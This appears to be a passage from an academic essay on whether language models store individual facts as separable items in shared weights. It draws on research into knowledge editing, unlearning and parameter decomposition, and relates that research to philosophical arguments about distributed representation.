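Storing the same fact in several layers can help a transformer reason in multiple steps. To name the capital of the country that contains a landmark, a model may first have to identify the country and then look up its capital. Information passes through the layers in order, so if only an early layer stored the capital, the model might identify the country too late to look up the capital. Elhelo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Feng and colleagues, which found that models store facts from later training redundantly across layers, and that this supports different kinds of multi-step reasoning.

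It is less clear whether a model uses the same weights for a fact in different languages. Elhelo and colleagues cite Blum and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models can develop either unified or separate representations of the same facts. Liu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through training and found that recall across languages depended mostly on how frequent a fact was, and less on transfer from other languages. The neuron that Yona and colleagues found for "Paris" doesn't show that languages share these weights, because the model could recognize the city the same way in every language and still store facts about it in different weights for different languages.

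### Whether several copies are one representation

Small sets of components in these models matter far more to one fact than to others, at least when the question has a certain format. Ramsey's picture of know-how superimposed on all the weights, with no particular mappings, is therefore too strong for them. But each fact doesn't have one place of its own either. Knowledge neurons serve many facts, entity neurons affect everything the model has learned about a person, and the important components change with the question.

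If a model stores a fact several times, it has several vehicles with the same content, just as a person can write "buy milk" both on paper and in a phone. It is harder to say whether the copies together amount to one stored belief. If each copy is complete, they could reasonably count as one belief stored several times, since any of them would support the same answers and inferences.

On Davies's account, a distinct piece of tacit knowledge needs a common cause for all the answers that depend on it. A model that stored one copy of a fact for open questions and another, in separate weights, for multiple-choice questions would be more like the device that plays a separate recording for each syllable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly associate understanding with connecting different presentations of a thing through a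 single representation, though they accept that language models use many mechanisms in parallel.

The weights for different formats can still work together. Elhelo and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B's direct answers with those it gave after reasoning in writing, using facts about which country a landmark is in. Switching off the weights for the format in use reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% after reasoning. Switching off the most important weights from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% after reasoning. When the model reasons, it seems to use weights that it hardly uses for a direct answer.

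This cooperation is a reason to treat the copies as parts of one representation, but they would also need to change together. If someone crosses "buy milk" off a paper list but leaves it on their phone, the two lists are separate records that happened to agree. After Davidson and colleagues updated their models, the models could name a new answer and still accept the old one. A model's different uses of a fact therefore don't always change together, even if they all depend on one store.

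## Changing or erasing one fact and leaving the rest

Ramsey and colleagues accepted that a sentence scattered across a computer's memory is still a separate item if someone could erase it without changing the others. Researchers can apply this test of selective change directly to a language model by changing or erasing one fact and checking whether the others stay the same.

The test allows other contents to change too. Ramsey and colleagues point out that when somebody tells Henry the car keys are in the refrigerator, he may also come to believe that they aren't in the ignition or in his jacket pocket, "but then again he may not." A fair test therefore has to distinguish changes that follow from the new fact from unrelated changes.

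### Writing a new fact into a weight matrix

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes one MLP layer's second weight matrix, the associative memory whose keys are activation patterns in the middle of the layer and whose values are the layer's outputs. To make a key k retrieve a new value v, ROME replaces the matrix W with

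Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the error, the new value minus what the matrix currently retrieves. Dividing by the number kᵀC⁻¹k scales the correction so that the new matrix retrieves exactly v for k. C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over a large sample of other keys, which Meng and colleagues took from Wikipedia text. It measures how heavily the model's keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse turns the change away from the directions they use most. Of all the matrices that retrieve v for k, the formula gives the one that changes the sampled keys' values least, measured by total squared error. Without C, it would be the delta rule with a step large enough to correct the whole error.

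A network with two weights shows what C does. With weights (1, 0.5), the network retrieves 1 for the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and 0.5 for the key (0, 1). Suppose an editor wants the key (1, 0) to retrieve 3 instead.

| Method | New weights | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0.6, 0.8) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delta rule | (3, 0.5) | 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
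| ROME, with C from the first two keys | (3, −1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| ROME, with C from all three keys | (3, −0.09) | 3 | 1.73 | −0.09 |

When C covers the first two keys, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), which is also the cue that Smolensky's method gives for reading the first item without crosstalk. The same direction therefore works for both reading an item and changing it cleanly. But this edit badly damages the answer to the third key, which C left out. Including that key in C only spreads the damage over two answers, because two weights can't keep two answers fixed while a third changes.

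To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME first computes a key. It runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations in the middle of the chosen layer at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, an output vector that makes the model complete a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Paris". The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. ROME then uses the formula to write the key and value into the matrix.

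The change is "rank one", meaning it is the product of one column and one row. It can alter every weight in the matrix, so the new item has no separate location, but it has its own term in the sum of the original weights and the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this distinctive pattern can help identify the edited layer.

The key contains only the subject, not the question about it, so ROME replaces everything this layer supplies when the model processes "Space Needle", not just the tower's location. Only the second aim of the search protects the other information about the tower.

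In the original 2022 results, editing looked selective. Meng and colleagues edited one false statement at a time into GPT-2 XL. The false answer became more probable than the true one for essentially every edited statement and for 96.4% of paraphrases. They also asked about similar subjects for which the original answer was correct. The correct answer was more probable than the false one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and 75.4% after. In GPT-J, the figures were 83.0% and 78.9%. Ordinary training on the false statement reduced GPT-2 XL's figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

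Meng and colleagues reported that changing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit.

### Consequences of an edit

If the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models answer questions about such consequences correctly. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions for which the model could supply the relevant facts before the edit. Average accuracy across the editing methods and models was still only 38% to 66%.

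The table gives ROME's results for GPT-2 XL. The examples concern an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| What the test requires | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |
| Logical consequences change | The new sibling's own siblings now include Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer carry over | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
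| Descriptions of the subject carry over | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against selective change, because the model had answered these questions correctly before the edit and its answers should have stayed the same. This result is to be expected from a key that contains only the subject. Meng and colleagues' test of similar subjects couldn't reveal the problem, because those subjects have different keys. Their test was also easier, since the right answer only had to be more probable than one rival, whereas Cohen and colleagues required the model to produce it.

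The other three rows are harder to interpret. A model that changes one fact and keeps the old version of its consequences may store them separately. Similarly, when a clerk corrects Messi's team in one file, his address in another file stays the same, which doesn't suggest that the two records are stored together.

However, when Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, the models had given the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them, depending on the model. In the rest, they gave a wrong or unrelated answer or avoided the question with words such as "unknown". These percentages understate how often old consequences survive, because the sample seems to include questions whose original answers were still correct after the edit, so repeating those answers wouldn't count as a failure. Even so, the edits often disrupted related knowledge without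 updating it.

Part of the problem is the editing method. Cohen and colleagues also tested putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. So the model could already work out many of the consequences, but it used the new fact less well when ROME wrote it into the weights.

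*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects of editing mainly to correlations in the model's internal space, which may not match the connections people see between facts.

### Damage that builds up

A single edit may do little harm, but hundreds of edits to the same matrix can ruin a model. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the reason from ROME's formula. An edit to fact i shifts the value of another fact, j, by the size of the correction multiplied by

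p(i, j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This number measures how much the two keys overlap after rescaling the space so that the model's keys use every direction equally. In the last row of the earlier table, the first and second keys overlap by 0.37, so raising the first answer by 2 raised the second by 0.73. The shifts from successive edits add up, and the earliest edits are disturbed most because more edits follow them.

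Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps among 128 facts in every layer of 11 language models. Most were close to zero, but each model had some large ones. Within a family of models, larger models generally had less overlap.

In the first layer of four models, the keys for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95. Hu and colleagues report that editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. They suggest that such pairs are closely related in content, but shared spelling may be a better explanation. The keys for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also overlapped almost completely, and the names in each pair end similarly. The key comes from the end of the name, and the model can do little by the first layer to combine that ending with the text before it.

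Hu and colleagues call the overlap "knowledge superposition" and conclude that it is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Knowledge superposition is different from superpositional storage. The original two-weight network allowed clean edits despite its shared weights, because its keys were at right angles. Hu and colleagues' result therefore shows that overlapping keys make clean edits difficult, but not that shared weights do.

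### Editing in directions that other facts don't use

If overlap causes the damage, an editor could restrict each change to directions that other keys don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this by projecting the change. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts into a matrix, K₀, and construct a projection, P, that removes every part of a change that would affect those keys. For any change Δ,

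(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for the protected facts stays exactly the same. The method also penalizes changes that would disturb earlier edits.

In the two-weight example, if (0.6, 0.8) is the only protected key, the unused direction is (0.8, −0.6). Moving 2.5 units along it adds (2, −1.5) to the weights, the same clean edit that ROME produced. If (0, 1) is also protected, no unused direction remains and the editor can't change anything.

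A real layer has far fewer than 100,000 dimensions, so its protected keys will usually leave few or no directions completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the keys' total use of it falls below a small threshold, which makes the guarantee approximate in practice. The guarantee also covers only facts whose keys the sample represents.

The method still helps a great deal. The table shows the effect of 2,000 successive edits on Llama 3 8B. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once. Because both measures compare the probabilities of two answers, random choices would score about 50%.

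| Method | Edited facts: new answer more probable | Similar subjects: original answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and tried the method on newer models. Their cleanest result came from Qwen2.5-3B. After 2,000 edits, it preferred the new answer for 99.8% of the edited facts, and its score for similar subjects had fallen only from 84.0% to 80.0%. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the design of these models breaks the method's assumptions. Gemma-2, for example, rescales an MLP layer's output before adding it to the running vector, so a change to the matrix may not have the effect the formula predicts.

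They also continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may eventually use up the free directions. This would fit the mathematics of associative memory, but it doesn't explain GPT-J's recovery. The margins of error indicate that they tested every edit made up to each test. If both of GPT-J's later figures come from a single run, thousands of edits stopped working and then worked again without being rewritten. An error in the evaluation at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely, and Suresh and Hariharan don't rule it out.

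Other damage is clearer. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even when they did well on the probability comparisons. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Editing replaces a model's answer, whereas *unlearning* is meant to remove something the model has learned and keep the rest. Developers want to use it on private or dangerous information, but harmless facts are just as good for testing whether it works.

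*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines exactly what it means to remove a fact. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. After complete removal, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the true year were 1949 and the model had originally learned that. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero, so nobody who examined the weights could do better than guess.

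Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger looked indirectly for information that unlearning had left behind. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They then retrained the model on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event tells you almost nothing about the year of another, so any answers the model recovered must have come largely from information still in the weights.

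Most of them returned. For knowledge from the model's original training, every method they tested left at least 88% of the original accuracy recoverable. Doshi and Stickland (2024) similarly found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data restored almost all of a model's earlier performance.

This evidence is stronger than the surviving log-probabilities that O'Neill and colleagues found after later training displaced a fact. Those might have reflected a general increase in the probability the model gave to strange statements. A general change can't supply the right year for each of many unrelated events, so the weights must still have carried specific information about each event.

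The answers also came back together, but this doesn't by itself show that the facts share one state. Unlearning may add one general tendency to withhold a group of facts, much as a single lock makes every letter in a filing cabinet inaccessible, and a little retraining then removes that tendency. In that case, the answers would return together whether or not the model stores the facts separately.

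Results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model just before the experiment. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that any information remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from brief additional training is shallow and easier to undo. Their test could also have missed remaining information if the model suppressed each birthday in a different part of the network, because retraining on some birthdays might not have released the others.

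### Models with the same outputs and different residues

Researchers can also measure residue by how quickly a model relearns what it lost, but they need to compare this with how quickly a model learns the same material for the first time. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two gave almost identical outputs.

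The bilingual model nevertheless relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in an arithmetic experiment, where the model was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Two models can therefore respond almost identically to the texts used to compare them while their weights retain different information. Clark had this kind of difference in mind when he argued that superposition shows up in later learning. So a change in a model's answers isn't enough to count an edit as an erasure.

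Lee and colleagues made unlearning more durable with *distillation*, which trains one model to copy another's outputs. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into one with random weights. The new model kept the desired abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material. Another version of the method uses less compute because it only partly scrambles the old weights before distillation. The less it scrambles them, the more traces of the unwanted abilities remain, which suggests that those traces are in the old weights.

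But distillation doesn't show whether one item can be erased from a shared store. It makes a new store without the item, which would work no matter how the original store held its contents. Ramsey and colleagues could have trained a new network without "Fish have eggs", but that wouldn't have shown that Network B held the proposition separately. Lee and colleagues also removed whole abilities, such as reading Korean, rather than single facts.

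### What clean and messy edits show

A clean edit doesn't show that a fact was stored separately, because the edit may have only overridden the old item. Within a single matrix, the difference between overriding and replacing hardly matters. After ROME changes the answer to (1, 0) from 1 to 3, the weights (3, −1) contain no trace of the 1, although somebody with a record of the edit could subtract the edit and recover it. In a transformer, however, other layers also contribute to the answer. Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, so the new answer may outweigh the old one. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit or erasure aimed at one question format may leave the fact intact in others.

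Deeb and Roger created a case in which suppressed facts certainly remained in the model. They taught a model a set of birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then froze those layers, preserving what they had learned, and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep the rest. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others, a result that looks like selective erasure. Retraining on part of the suppressed set soon brought accuracy back to 83%.

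An edit that disturbs other facts is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show that those facts are encoded together with the edited one. AlphaEdit damaged Llama 3 8B much less than ROME did, although both started from the same weights, so much of ROME's damage came from the method. Some changes to other facts may also be correct. If an edit moves Messi to a team in a different league, the model should change his league too.

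As with any claim that a stored fact is causally distinct, the same search should find nothing for a fact the model never learned. Stronger evidence of selective change would also combine several results:

- The old answer disappears however the question is worded, in every format and in both directions. It doesn't return when the model trains on other facts, and the model relearns it no faster than a comparable fact that it never knew.
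- Unrelated facts keep their original probabilities. The most demanding cases are other facts about the same subject and facts whose keys overlap most with the edited one.
- Consequences change if the model works them out from the edited fact, but may stay the same if it stores them separately. Researchers could estimate which are which by stating the new fact in a prompt and checking which answers change.
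- The method works for facts chosen at random and continues to work as the number of changes grows.

Even this pattern would be weaker evidence about ordinary networks if developers had trained the model to keep its contents separate.

The two birthday experiments each show about half of the pattern. In the first, two unlearning methods left little detectable trace of the birthdays and largely preserved the model's general knowledge, but they targeted the whole set of birthdays at once. In the second, the model no longer produced some birthdays but still produced others of exactly the same kind, although the missing ones were still in its weights.

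## Splitting weights into separate components

Researchers are now looking for something much like the hidden coding that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their case. They try to write a network's trained weights as a sum of components, so that only a few are needed for any given input and removing the others leaves the output unchanged. Goodfire, a company that does much of this work, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. It should be possible to remove this fact without harming the model's performance on prompts for which it isn't needed.

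Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that stores "The sky is blue" using neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that a single vector in the space of all the network's weights would still implement this knowledge. The vector would be like 4·k2 in the two-weight network, which has no separate location because it changes both weights, but is still a distinct term in the sum that makes up the weights.

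### How the inputs can select one sum

The weights (4.24, −1.41) can be split into 2·k1 and 4·k2, or into (4.24, 0) and (0, −1.41). Suppose the network only ever receives the cues k1 and k2. The output for each cue then depends on both components of the second split but only one component of the first, so removing the other doesn't change that output. No other pair of nonzero components has this property, so choosing the split with the fewest active components per cue recovers the trainer's two items without any record of the training.

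The same preference works when keys overlap. The weights (1, 0.5) give 1 for both keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and they split into (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each component gives 1 for one key and 0 for the other. Under this choice, the first item's share of the weights is what someone must subtract to remove that item without changing the answer to the other key, rather than what training on the item added.

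A single component equal to the whole weight vector also needs only one component per cue, so researchers need another reason to prefer two components. The selected components also depend on the cues. If the original network received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same preference would select (4.24, 0) and (0, −1.41). The components therefore describe the weights together with the inputs the network receives.

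### Measuring the three requirements

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components to meet three requirements:

- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights. The measure is the average squared difference between the two.
- *Minimality*: each input needs as few components as possible. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and penalizes any change in the output.
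- *Simplicity*: each component uses as few layers, and as few independent directions within each layer, as possible. A penalty on the component's matrices approximates this.

Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller pieces, each a rank-one matrix that reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Small networks learn to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then weakens each piece by a random amount, with its importance setting the minimum strength it keeps. A piece with an importance of 0.3, for example, keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength. Training penalizes both changes in the output and high importance scores.

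Random weakening prevents the method from treating two pieces as idle just because their effects cancel. When k1 is the cue, the two halves of 4·k2, (2.83, 0) and (0, −2.83), contribute 2 and −2. Removing both doesn't change the answer, but removing only one does, so both count as active if they are separate pieces. If 4·k2 is a single piece, it counts as idle, because removing any fraction of it leaves the answer unchanged. Whether the second item is active therefore depends on how the weights are divided.

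### Toy networks with known components

Both methods were tested on Elhage and colleagues' toy model, whose weight matrix has one column for each feature, and these columns are the natural candidates for the true components. In one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10, both methods found the columns' directions almost perfectly. APD's components were only 89% and 94% as long as the columns on average, respectively, while SPD's were within about 1% of the columns' lengths.

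This result says little about superpositional storage, because no two columns have a weight in common.

Another toy network is a better test because it computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into these neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. The functions therefore share weights, but their contributions can be separated. The inputs made the task easier because they arrive along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and so overlap very little.

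The two methods gave different results for the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD divided it into about 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that act together as one block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had been unsure which result to expect. They favor SPD's result and attribute APD's to a poorly chosen setting for the number of active components. So even in a network built for such tests, researchers didn't know all the true components in advance.

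Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also extended the five-feature model with a matrix that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged. SPD split this matrix into two pieces, not five. This seems right, since the matrix does the same thing for every feature, but it means a correct decomposition needn't have a separate piece for each item.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used another method to split a toy network into ten parts, each of which corresponded strongly to one input feature.

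### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, adds a search for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. It also penalizes components that are active on many inputs, which favors two components over one in the two-weight network. If each cue appears once, the penalty is proportional to 2 for the pair 2·k1 and 4·k2, and to about 3.2 for the single component.

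VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 main weight matrices. On average, 205 were important at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent point in training |
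|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces don't add up exactly to the original weights, which is why using all of them still gives a slightly higher loss.

Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces mattered a great deal. A search for the most harmful combination made the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps, and by 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, because a search can exploit tiny effects of pieces that are inactive for practical purposes. But they consider their decomposition less robust than it should be.

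Many of the pieces have recognizable roles. One responds to the word "it", and others respond to opening brackets. After the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing two pieces lowers this to 0.046, and the model then favors other closing symbols. However, a fuller account of this prediction includes 158 pieces.

The researchers also edited one piece that responds to the start of emoticons, to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They call the example cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

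### Single facts and larger models

The best candidates for pieces that store single facts come from an experiment on GPT-2 small. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a version of SPD to just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP layer, they found two pieces active only for Bryant's name and one active only for Woods's. Suppressing the pieces for one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

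A decomposition based on two sentences can't separate the fact that Bryant plays basketball from everything else the model knows about him, because neither sentence requires the model to know any other fact about him. The resulting components may be more like the neurons that Yona and colleagues found in early layers, which affect a model's knowledge of a person in general.

VPD has done poorly on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models. To test whether a piece had a coherent role, they gave a language model four texts that activated the piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table also gives results for their own method, ASPD.

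| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

ASPD ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations, similar to the features a sparse autoencoder finds, and switches the piece on only when that feature is present. The pieces that are switched on must together reproduce the matrix's output, but the full set doesn't have to add up to the original weights. The pieces could therefore be a good substitute for the matrix without being parts of it.

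Some evidence suggests that they do correspond to parts of it. When Cao and colleagues subtracted selected pieces from Qwen's actual weights, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as when they subtracted random pieces. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

### Curvature and separation by design

Another approach uses the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a particular direction. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses it to separate weight directions involved in reciting memorized text from those involved in more general behavior. For each MLP matrix, the method finds the main directions of the input activations and output gradients, and combines them into rank-one pieces.

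The curvature is an average over many texts. Changing a direction that many texts depend on does widespread damage, so that direction has high average curvature. A direction needed for only one memorized passage can have low average curvature, even if that passage depends on it heavily.

In the two-weight network, if 99% of the cues are k1 and 1% are k2, this method recovers both keys exactly. If the cues are equally common, every direction has the same curvature, so the method can't identify the keys. It also can't recover keys that overlap, because the directions it finds are always at right angles. It is therefore better at separating rare content from common content than at separating one fact from another.

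Developers can also separate contents during training. Gradient routing controls which weights each training example can change, so that chosen material ends up in a chosen part of the network. Memorization sinks reserve particular neurons for texts that recur in the training data. Deeb and Roger similarly taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers.

A network can be designed to keep some contents in separate locations and still work, but this does not show that ordinary training produces the same arrangement. Such a network could be a good test for decomposition methods, because researchers would know where the contents were and could check whether a method found them.

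### Real units or imposed ones

Researchers look for sparse, simple components, so finding some doesn't prove the network is organized that way. One could invent a separate component for every training text and activate only that one when the text appears. This would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. VPD guards against this by requiring the output to stay the same when other components are partly or fully switched on.

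The number of pieces VPD finds is also fairly stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If the method could split the weights arbitrarily, one would expect it to use more pieces when more were available.

But different runs find different pieces. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average similarity between each piece and its closest match in another run was only 0.28, where 1 means identical. Untrained pieces scored 0.01. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because pieces that always act together can be divided in many equivalent ways, like the two pieces of the added matrix in the toy model. Grouping pieces that tend to be active together should remove much of this kind of disagreement, but it raised the similarity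 only to 0.32. The researchers did not carefully tune the grouping method, so this isn't conclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that there may be many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

VPD could also miss single facts that have their own components. The count of about 10,000 components excludes any with an average importance below one in a million. If a fact matters at fewer than one token in a million, its component would fall below this threshold, and leaving it out would barely affect the training loss. Virginia Woolf's authorship of *A Room of One's Own* could easily be such a fact.

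Most of the pieces found so far have more general roles. In GPT-2 small, for example, Cao and colleagues hoped to find a piece that responds to tokens after "John", but found only a more general one that responds to any token after a name. A model made of such pieces might store a fact only as a combination of them, as in Nichani and colleagues' design, where "France" and "capital" each add to the score for "Paris". The weights would then divide into real components, but removing the one for "capital" would damage the model's answers about every country.
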